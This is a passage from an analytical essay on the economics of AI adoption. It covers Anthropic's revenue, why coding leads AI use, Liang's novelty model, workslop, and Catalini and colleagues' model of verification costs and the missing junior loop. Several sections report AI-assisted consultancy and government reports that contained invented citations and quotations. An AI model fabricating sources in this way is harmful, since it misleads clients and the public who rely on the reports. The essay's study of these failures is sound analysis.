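Even so, the sums are small relative to the customers' total costs. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with costs of $10 billion a year would pay less than $10 million. Ignoring the time staff spend learning the tools, the company would break even if the tools saved it 0.1% of its costs. Even a return of five times the price would be less than 0.5% of costs, which an executive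 could fail to notice. Bills can therefore grow rapidly while nine in ten executives see no effect.

The company's revenue is also concentrated. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of it, or some $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, so a few buyers can shift the apparent balance between coding and other work by changing supplier.

### Why revenue is not value

Buyers expect to gain roughly the price of a product at minimum, and they often gain much more. Suppose an in-house lawyer costs her employer $100 an hour and uses a $75 monthly subscription. If she saves the Danish average of 3% of her time, that is nearly five hours in a 160-hour month, worth $480. Even if only a quarter of those hours turned into useful work, the employer would gain $120, more than the subscription costs. The model maker would see only $75 a month in revenue and might conclude that lawyers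 have little interest in the product. A programmer with the same hourly cost who uses $1,500 of AI services a month has to save 15 hours to break even.

Usage-based prices further distort the comparison, because customers pay for the amount of text a model processes rather than for what the result is worth. A model can comment on a ten-page contract in one pass, while a coding agent may go through many rounds of editing and testing, and the customer pays for each round, including the failed ones. Automatic checks make these long runs possible, so checking adds to software's lead in revenue by increasing the bill as well as by improving the work. If the agent needs ten attempts, the seller earns roughly ten times as much as it would from one, but the customer still gets one working change.

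Price cuts can also reduce spending without reducing value. According to the prospectus, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who kept doing the same tasks would get the same benefit while paying Anthropic about 40% less. Anthropic's revenue from that customer would hold steady only if they did about two thirds more tasks. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, and that without them revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

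Whether customers find more tasks for AI as its price falls depends on the field. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, argues that companies may build more software when it gets cheaper, while processing insurance claims or reviewing contracts faster may only reduce the work there is to do. For example, if the price of an hour's worth of AI work halves, a software company with a long list of unbuilt features might buy three times as much and spend 50% more, while an insurer with the same number of claims would spend half as much. AI revenue from the software company would rise and revenue from the insurer would fall, even though both customers are better off and the insurer may have gained more for each dollar.

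Customers can also pay too much. Companies may buy AI because their competitors do, or let staff run up bills that nobody compares with the results. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", and that an early investor in Anthropic said companies were becoming aware of how much they spend on Claude. Some revenue has little to do with office work. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and some outside experts quoted by Fried believe many of them were questioning Claude on a huge scale to train other models.

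Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lorica. Both figures include the cost of training new models, so the first doesn't show whether customers in 2025 paid less than it cost to serve them. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so it wasn't selling below cost overall in that quarter.

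Businesses that were customers a year ago now spend about nine times as much with Anthropic, although many started from very little. They would be unlikely to do so if the tools were worthless to them, and some of that money comes from non-programmers who pay by the month and could cancel. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers do more than $40 trillion worth of work a year. Its annual revenue, at the third quarter's pace, is about 0.17% of that. If every dollar spent on Claude produced three dollars of benefit, the total would equal about half a percent of the value of knowledge work, and most of it could still come from software.

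## Other explanations for software's lead

Software differs from legal work in many ways besides having compilers and tests. Code is text, there is a lot of it online, and the people who build language models write it every day. Any of these differences could explain why programmers spend more on models than lawyers do. Comparing software with law can't show which differences matter, because they all favour software. We can learn more from fields that share only some of software's advantages. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

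| Field | Mostly text? | Many public examples? | Can a machine check it? | Is the background written down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Chip design | Yes | Few | Largely, by simulation | Mostly |
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Mostly, in the text itself |
| Slides | No | Some | Hardly, but a person can quickly | Partly |
| Bookkeeping | Mostly numbers | Few | Partly | Partly |
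| Customer support | Yes | Few | Hardly | Mostly, in help pages and customer records |

### Text, tools and training data

Karpathy attributes software's lead to code being text and to programmers already having tools such as diffs. His explanation predicts that models will do worse on slides than on legal prose. The verification account predicts the opposite, because a manager can spot a bad slide in seconds, while a brief takes hours to check. The evidence so far favours Karpathy. Staff in a British government department made slides faster but worse with Microsoft's Copilot, while law students in the *AI-Powered Lawyering* trial were more productive on most tasks. But the two groups used different tools, which may explain the difference.

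A PowerPoint file is a bundle of text files, which an agent can edit. But the text gives the position of each object as numbers, and the agent needs a picture of the finished slide to see that a label covers half a chart. This obstacle should shrink as models get better at reading images. Claude Fable 5.1 already makes a basic chart acceptably on the first try most of the time, by Epoch AI's standard, and nobody had to invent an automatic check for charts first. Karpathy's explanation doesn't cover Patel's transcripts and Matuschak's flashcards, which are entirely text.

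The second explanation is that models have seen more good examples of code than of other work. Examples of the exact job can help a lot. On the Bangladeshi land records, a small model trained on pages that staff had already typed beat the far more capable Claude Opus 5.5. But the quantity of public text can't be the whole explanation, because the internet holds much more ordinary prose than code, and courts publish their decisions. Code may be better training material because so much of it comes with tests or a discussion of why it failed, in which case the advantage still comes from verification.

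Translation and chip design could help distinguish the two explanations. Many texts exist in two languages, but no program can tell whether a translation is faithful, and a person checking one has to read both versions. Translation should therefore be one of the best uses of a model if training data matters most, and one of the worst if premise 4 is right. People routinely translate web pages and messages by machine, which counts against the strong form of the argument about checking, although mistakes in most of those texts do little harm.

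Chip design is the reverse case. Engineers describe a circuit in a language much like a programming language and can check it by simulation before anyone manufactures it, but models have few examples to learn from because companies keep most of their designs secret. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) counts chip-design optimisation among the jobs that AI already dominates, which seems to suggest that checking matters more than examples. But a program that improves a layout by scoring each version with a formula needs few examples anyway. A fairer test would be whether language models write new circuits as well as they write new websites.

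Bookkeeping also has good automatic checks but few public examples. The finding that accounting firms closed their books sooner with AI therefore fits the verification explanation better than the training-data one, though it didn't come from a randomised trial.

### Tools built for the builders

AI companies employ far more programmers than accountants, and those programmers can try a new coding tool as soon as it exists and give feedback directly to the person who built it. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated a 50% productivity gain. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* notes that these engineers get the newest models early and build the technology themselves, and that the company doesn't claim the findings apply directly elsewhere. The gain is also self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable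 such estimates are.

On this account, software's lead should shrink once companies put the same effort into tools for other work, even if that work gets no easier to check. Early signs of this include the quick adoption of Claude Cowork. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now closes more sales per salesperson, processes more contracts and produces more code per person. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so salespeople would have closed more deals even without AI.

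The same study also supports the verification account. Reading everything their Claude agents produce would take even non-technical staff half the working week. They have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

Customer support fits the explanation badly, because AI engineers don't deal with refunds and late payments in their own work. Yet Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* reports that customer service remains a mainstay of the requests businesses send through Anthropic's API, especially automated help with payments and billing. The causation may also be reversed, with AI companies starting on code because they could improve their models fastest there. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* calls coding the "proving ground" for agents.

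### Unwritten context

A programming project records much of its own background, so an agent can read the existing code, the tests, the descriptions of past changes and the list of known faults. Suppose a lawyer is drafting a lease for a landlord who mentioned over lunch that she hopes to sell the building next year. No file records this, and the model's draft gives the tenant a ten-year term with no way for a new owner to end it. The lawyer sees the problem in seconds, but the draft is still useless because the model didn't know about the possible sale.

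This explanation has some support. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's office tasks when the prompts gave it less context. Anthropic found that coding agents do better work for users who bring more understanding, so the agent doesn't replace the user's knowledge of the field. In Anthropic's survey of companies that build agents, the main obstacles were connecting them to existing systems (46%), access to good data (42%) and getting staff to change how they work (39%). Checking the agents' work wasn't among the top three, although the answers depend on the options the survey offered.

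Programmers also rely on unwritten context. In METR's first trial, developers who knew their projects well were slower with AI tools, even though the tools could read the code. Much of what the developers knew about their projects' conventions was presumably not written down.

On this view, customer support should be easy to automate. Karpathy told Patel that he would look at call centres for early automation, because the job involves only a database, the employee and the customer. He expected AI to take perhaps 80% of the volume, with people handling the rest and each supervising about five AIs. The billing requests in Anthropic's API traffic fit his forecast, but they don't rule out the verification account. The record that supplies the context also makes the answer easy to check, since a program can compare a refund with the original payment.

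A trial could test more directly whether missing context is the obstacle by giving lawyers the same model with and without the client's emails and old contracts. If it is, access to the files should save time even though a finished draft takes just as long to check.

### The novelty bottleneck

Telling a model what you want also takes effort, and Liang's paper tries to work out how much. It treats a task as E separate decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, even if the choice itself is unoriginal. Suppose a company wants a travel expense policy that involves 100 decisions. Seventy of them, such as asking for receipts, would be the same at almost any company. The other thirty, such as the hotel price limit and who may approve exceptions, depend on this company, so ν is 0.3.

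The person's effort has four parts: stating what they want, checking the output, correcting it, and dividing the work into pieces that the agent can handle. Liang assumes that each part grows in proportion to the size of the task, so the total is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up. A person working without AI spends 1 unit per decision.

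In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel, and the agent gets 95% of the routine decisions right but only 30% of the novel ones. The person then does 0.84 units of work per decision, only slightly less than the 1 unit needed without AI. With a better agent, which gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right and catches four fifths of its own mistakes, the work falls to 0.36 units. The person spends 0.30 of those units stating what they want, so even if checking and correcting took no effort, the job would go at most 3.3 times as fast as by hand.

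Liang then crosses novelty with verifiability, the degree to which a machine can check the result.

| | A machine can check the output | A person has to check the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Simple bug fixes: the agent works almost alone | Standard reports: the person reviews |
| **Novel** | A new algorithm with tests: the person states the goal and the agent tries until it passes | Product strategy: the person states the goal and reviews |

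Human effort remains in the bottom left cell because a checker needs a standard to compare the output with. Before a program could instantly check whether the travel policy matched the company's wishes, somebody would have to enter the thirty choices into it, which is the same work as telling them to the agent. Likewise, somebody writing a software test for the online shop's discount has to decide whether a voucher comes off before or after the 10%.

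Liang isn't consistent about how much automatic checking helps. The text argues that it reduces the effort of checking and correcting but not of stating what one wants. But one of the paper's formulas makes that effort fall as well:

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

Here v runs from 0, when no machine check exists, to 1, when the check is perfect. With ν at 0.3, perfect checking cuts the person's effort from 0.37 to 0.08. If the first term stayed at ν, as argued in the text, the effort would fall only to 0.32. The formula makes sense when the test already exists, as with a contest problem that has an answer key, because the agent can keep trying until it passes. The argument in the text holds when writing the test is most of the job.

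The model also assumes that checking takes little work, at most 0.05 units per decision, but GDPval's graders took 27% as long to review a product as the expert took to make it. If checking takes 0.27 units instead of 0.02, the better agent leaves the person 0.61 units of work per decision, and checking takes nearly as much work as stating the goal. So the model shows that other work would still take effort even if checking took none, but it doesn't show that checking is unimportant.

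Liang admits that the proportional growth is built into the assumptions and could fail in two ways. One instruction can settle many decisions at once ("do what our German office does"), and an agent that learned during the task would need fewer answers as it went on. The simulations only work out the consequences of the assumptions, and nobody has measured ν separately from the results it is meant to explain. Liang attributes the slowdown METR found to high novelty, but the time developers spent cleaning up the AI's code would also explain it.

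The paper points to one comparison that is hard to explain by differences in verification. Agents solved 65% to 75% of SWE-bench Verified, whose issues are mostly routine, but only 19% to 21% of SWE-EVO, where the changes are newer and spread over several files. Both benchmarks test software work, so a lack of compilers and tests can't explain the gap. The size of the SWE-EVO tasks might, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The scores are from 2025 or early 2026, before the current models.

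A cleaner test would compare tasks that are slow to check with tasks that are slow to describe. A summary of a long report is easy to ask for but slow to check, while a company logo is quick to check but slow to describe, because clients often don't know what they want until they see it. If checking is the main obstacle, models should save more time on logos, and if stating the goal is, they should save more on summaries. Staff at the British department did summaries slightly better and faster with Copilot, but nobody seems to have compared those gains with gains on logos.

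### Where companies found value

Another explanation is that firms gain little from AI until they rebuild their work around it. If a proposal takes two hours to write and then waits two weeks for three managers to approve it, writing it in ten minutes hardly helps. PYMNTS cites a Deloitte finding that only 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply transform their core processes and products, while the rest become more efficient without changing their underlying operations.

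The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies, including law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies. It found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), some companies let one person run a whole process from start to finish. Others moved staff to tasks that models can't do and that now slow the rest of the work, including code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions.

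Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off.

Anthropic sells Claude and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that customers should build their work around AI. The study covers 58 of its customers, picked for variety, so the percentages don't represent the whole economy. It leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up, or never saw a use for it. But the study does report many failures. Some tasks got no faster, a chief investment officer found forecasts that rested on outdated assumptions, and a few enthusiasts sent colleagues seven-page instructions written by Claude.

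Some of the value outside software came from code. Huxiu describes quality-control staff at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built a tool to monitor filtration rates, and a former airport operations manager who built one to track vehicles. Faisal reports that 80% of about 100 AI-built tools automated work people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. An AI company would probably count all this as coding, though the benefit goes to a factory or an airport. So although coding dominates revenue, as Patel observes, less of the value stays inside the software industry than this suggests.

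The reorganisation account predicts that two firms with the same work and tools will gain very different amounts depending on how they organise themselves, while the verification account predicts similar gains because drafts take equally long to check at both. In Denmark, daily chatbot use was far more common where employers encouraged it, but encouraging use isn't the same as reorganising work, and those workplaces showed no change in total pay or employment.

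Reorganising and checking are hard to tell apart in practice, because much of the reorganising consists of finding people to check AI's work. Moving staff to code review is one example. Another is at law firms, where Huxiu reports that junior lawyers now review AI's first drafts with senior ones, so that the juniors still learn to judge a document.

### What the evidence can't yet separate

Even in software, where checking is easiest, companies leave much of the technology unused. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematics tasks, but that Claude's use covers only 33%. The 94% is an estimate that may be too high, and the 33% leaves out other companies' models. Still, a gap that wide suggests that something besides the lack of automatic checks is slowing adoption,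 perhaps habit, missing context or old ways of working.

Data on delays don't distinguish between the explanations either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The figure doesn't show whether that person needs to read what the agent has done, decide what they want, or find a fact that only they know.

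The verification account explains slides and translation least well. It best explains bookkeeping and the half week of reading that Anthropic's non-technical staff would face. An experiment could split lawyers into four groups, all using a model, with or without the client's files and with or without a program that checks each citation and quotation. It would measure how long each group takes to finish a document. If the files saved more time than the checker, missing context would be the bigger obstacle in that kind of work. Companies that sell legal tools could run this trial, since they already control both features.

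## Work that is used without being checked

The argument about checking depends on people checking the work, and many don't. In Noy and Zhang's writing trial, most people with ChatGPT submitted its text unedited. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI wrote more of them. When nobody checks, premise 4 no longer limits the time saved. Whether the work has value then depends on how often it is wrong and whom the mistakes hurt.

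Mistakes in unchecked work often do little harm. If a model plans a family's holiday and sends them to a museum on a day it is closed, they lose a morning, and they chose not to check the opening hours. A misspelt word on a poster does no harm if the person who asked for the poster sees it before printing. A model that sorts ten thousand photographs into folders can misplace a few hundred without much harm, provided it doesn't delete any. Even when mistakes are expensive, checking wastes time once they are rare enough, as Lijo's formula showed.

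But Lijo's formula counts everyone's time, and a worker deciding whether to check may count only their own. cURL, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to receive reports of security flaws from people hoping for a reward. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* cites cURL's maintainer's account that in 2025 about a fifth of the reports came from AI and only about one in twenty was valid. A sender can produce a plausible report in minutes, and the maintainers then have to investigate it. The maintainer considered dropping the rewards.

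### Reports with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare claimants. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited research papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, who studies welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the press.

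Letters released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, show that it learned of the errors in August, when a journalist forwarded an academic's list of them. One cited article existed under a different title, but the academic said Deloitte had used it to support advice on software design, when its author was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. In September Deloitte told the finance department that AI tools had summarised a legal case and completed citations, and had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that nobody had told it that AI was the cause. It demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract price, and Deloitte repaid it.

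Deloitte maintains that the faulty footnotes don't affect its findings and recommendations. That may be true, since the review also examined the system's code. If so, the footnotes weren't supporting the findings, and a reader couldn't have checked a recommendation by following them.

Similar accusations followed. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health staffing report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to fake studies. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents, according to Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* had found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations were accurate, and it mentions earlier investigations of Deloitte and Ernst & Young. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced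 after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported similar accusations against PwC, so all of the Big Four accounting firms have now been accused. In November, Accenture was accused of publishing research with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it has an interest in finding such cases, but the Financial Times verified its findings on KPMG. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) says that nobody has confirmed how much AI contributed to the KPMG report. People also made up references before language models existed, but a person who got only five matches out of 45 would be unusually careless.

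The clearest case of harm to outsiders comes from the American health department. In June 2026 it required organisations with teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", and gave seven citations in support. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), two of the cited articles didn't exist, and three were attributed to journals that had never published them. The real articles that the department might have meant didn't support the claims either. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the changes and called such citations a hallmark of AI (HealthDay, 2026). The use of AI is therefore an inference, and Public Citizen quotes the judge as finding other requirements unexplained too. But two counties and two charities had to go to court, and one of their lawyers had to trace each citation.

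Expert readers miss fake references too. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* cites a report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that papers accepted by NeurIPS contained more than 100 such citations in total. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, so most of its references are presumably genuine.

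Nearly all these cases involve citations, probably because an outsider can check a citation but can't tell from a published report whether a consultant misread the interviews. The known cases are therefore likely to over-represent invented sources and under-represent bad reasoning. They also don't show how common unchecked work is, because investigators publicise the bad reports and nobody counts the sound ones.

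### Workslop

Most unchecked work never reaches the public. "Workslop" is polished but useless AI output that one worker passes to another, who then has to interpret, correct or redo it. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab popularised the word in September 2025 with a survey of 1,150 American office workers. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. These workers estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with, and the researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each worker affected, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

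These figures are weak evidence. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and they estimated the lost hours from memory. A bad memo written by hand would also have wasted their time. The survey didn't count the time senders saved, or the good documents that nobody noticed were written by AI.

Even if we take the estimate of $9 million a year at face value, the loss from workslop wouldn't cancel the gains. Spread over the whole company, it is about $76 per worker per month. If every worker also saved 3% of their time, the average that Danish chatbot users reported, that would be worth about $190 a month at $40 an hour. Workslop would then cancel about 40% of the saving. A better study would give colleagues a mixture of unlabeled AI-written and human-written documents and measure how long they took to use each one.

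### Cost to automate and cost to verify

Looking up 45 references takes perhaps a day, but a firm with a reputation to protect may still profit from skipping it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work. The paper's model compares two costs for every task in the economy.

The cost to automate is what it costs to have an AI agent do the task, and it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is

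c_H = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time a mistake takes to show up (milliseconds for a compiler error, years for an investment in a start-up), and S is the expert's experience. Experienced people spot a problem before it happens, which makes checking cheaper. But if experts' pay rises faster than their experience, hiring more experienced ones makes checking more expensive.

A firm automates a task if the agent costs less than a worker. It pays for checking only if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two comparisons divide work into four zones.

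| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: typing up handwritten land records | Runaway risk zone: drafting a long contract whose flaws may surface years later |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: mending a pipe, which visibly leaks or doesn't | Pure tacit zone: deciding which start-up founders to back |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can do 50% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 40%, the gap is 10 percentage points. If more computing power raises the first share to 90% and the second stays the same, the gap grows to 50 points. The gap can understate the danger, as the paper acknowledges. If both shares are 50% but only 20% of tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero, yet for 30% of all tasks,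 agents can do the work cheaply and people can't afford to verify it.

Suppose a consultancy's AI-written reports have a 10% chance of containing a mistake that wastes 200 hours of the reader's time, and that ten hours of checking would catch it. The expected harm is 20 hours per report, so checking is worthwhile for the firm and reader combined. But if the firm would bear only a quarter of the harm, through a partial refund, checking would save it an expected five hours and take ten, so it won't check. It would check only if it bore more than half the harm.

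Competition makes this worse. A rival that skips the check can charge less, and a client who can't tell the reports apart will choose the cheaper one. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one the "Trojan Horse" because the faulty work looks like real output. They warn of a "hollow economy" in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is useless.

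### Which parts rest on data

The paper contains no new measurements. It derives its conclusions from equations, and cites other people's studies in support.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents become cheaper than people at more and more tasks | Assumed in the model, and consistent with falling prices and rising test scores |
| The cost of checking doesn't fall with computing power | Assumed, since computing power doesn't appear in the formula |
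| Firms check too little when others bear the harm | Follows from assuming that firms maximise profit; the consulting cases fit, but nobody has measured how common this is |
| Using AI to check AI lets through shared mistakes | The size of the effect is assumed, though Kohli measured substantial overlap between models' errors |
| Automation reduces the work that trains beginners | Assumed in the model, with some employment data in support |

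The formula for the cost of verifying is the weakest part. It uses the time before a mistake comes to light, which is often very different from the time needed to find it. A flaw in a contract may take ten years to come to light, but a good lawyer can find many such flaws in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues reply that whoever approves the work remains responsible for the whole period. That burden is real, but a person who writes the contract by hand bears it too, so it isn't a particular disadvantage of using an agent.

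In the simplified model, unchecked agents' work also drifts away from what people want faster as the gap widens. The evidence so far on ordinary office tasks suggests the opposite, since GDPval's experts judged far more drafts good enough within a few months of GPT-5's release. Better drafts would reduce the harm from skipping the check even if checking got no cheaper.

Some of the paper's historical examples don't support its argument. One is Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued homes the company was buying in 2021. Zillow bought those homes with its own money, so it bore much of the loss and had a strong reason to check the algorithm's prices. This looks more like a case of trusting the algorithm too much than of passing a cost to others.

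### The missing junior loop

People learn to check work by doing it. A junior lawyer who has drafted fifty leases notices when the fifty-first lacks a break clause. If models draft the leases, firms need fewer juniors now and will have fewer people able to review leases in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their simplified model, experience settles at

S = (routine work + practice) / d

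where d is the rate at which experience fades or retires. Suppose d is 10% a year and people spend half their time on routine work, with no separate practice. Experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to a fifth of their time, it settles at 2, and the cost of verifying rises two and a half times. The change is slow. At this rate, half of the fall takes about seven years, so firms could cut their trainees for several years before anyone noticed that reviews were getting worse.

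The employment evidence is suggestive. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mainly replaces work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* adds that large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023, but those companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back anyway. Denmark saw a similar decline, but employers that had adopted chatbots didn't account for it.

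Even a real fall in junior hiring wouldn't prove that future checkers will be worse. The best evidence for that link comes from surgery, where a 2019 study found that trainees got much less practice once robots were used, and that some learned the skills unofficially. But surgery is physical, and people may learn differently from drafting leases.

The equation also leaves out a possible remedy. In it, experience grows through routine work and practice but not through checking, which seems too pessimistic. A junior lawyer who reviews an AI draft with a senior lawyer and hears why a clause was rejected presumably learns something. Nobody seems to have compared lawyers trained this way with lawyers who wrote their own drafts.

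### Liability, insurance, disclosure and training

Liability makes the firm pay for the harm its unchecked work causes. In the consultancy example, a firm that bore the full 20 hours would spend ten on checking. But it pays only if someone finds the mistake and traces it to the firm. Suppose checking every reference in the Australian report would have cost A$5,000. If the only penalty were losing the last instalment, skipping the check would have saved the firm money on average whenever the chance of having to repay was below about 5%. If the penalty were repaying the whole fee, that threshold would fall to about 1%. Bad publicity adds to the penalty, and probably costs the firm more than the refund.

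Liability works better against invented citations, which outsiders can find, than against poor advice, which a client may never recognise. Court sanctions work against invented citations for the same reason. The law also limits what professional firms owe. Deloitte's letters to the Australian department, for example, include a notice that an approved scheme caps its liability. But unlimited liability might lead firms to refuse to use models even where a mistake does little harm.

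Insurance helps with harm that is rare but too large for one firm to pay for. An insurer can also charge less to firms that check AI-assisted work, as it could with lawyers' malpractice cover. But it has to know how often such work fails and whether a client really checked it. Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reports and records of what agents did, so that insurers can price the risk. Without that information, a firm with full cover has less reason to check than a firm with no cover. They also expect the best experts to gather in a few firms rich enough to guarantee their work, which would leave small clients with unchecked work.

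Disclosure is the least expensive remedy, but it achieves the least by itself. Deloitte acknowledged to the department that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Clients also learn little from a notice that a firm used AI when most firms do. A statement of what somebody checked and how would be more useful, for example "we opened every source, but we did not rerun the calculations". The client could then check the rest or ask for a lower price. If the statement were false, liability would also be easier to prove.

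None of these measures trains anyone. Firms could keep some drafting for beginners, or have them write a clause unaided before they see the model's version, but the firm pays for this and a rival can then hire the trainee. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports that Catalini doubts rules restricting AI to a supporting role would survive competition. The paper proposes simulated practice instead, with AI generating the cases, and public money for training. It has no data on how well such practice works. It also says that simulation can't take people beyond what is already known.

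Stricter liability would make it more urgent to train checkers, because demand for experienced ones would rise at once, while new ones take years to train. If firms kept hiring fewer beginners, checkers' pay would rise, and so would the cost of each review, until some clients could afford only unchecked work.
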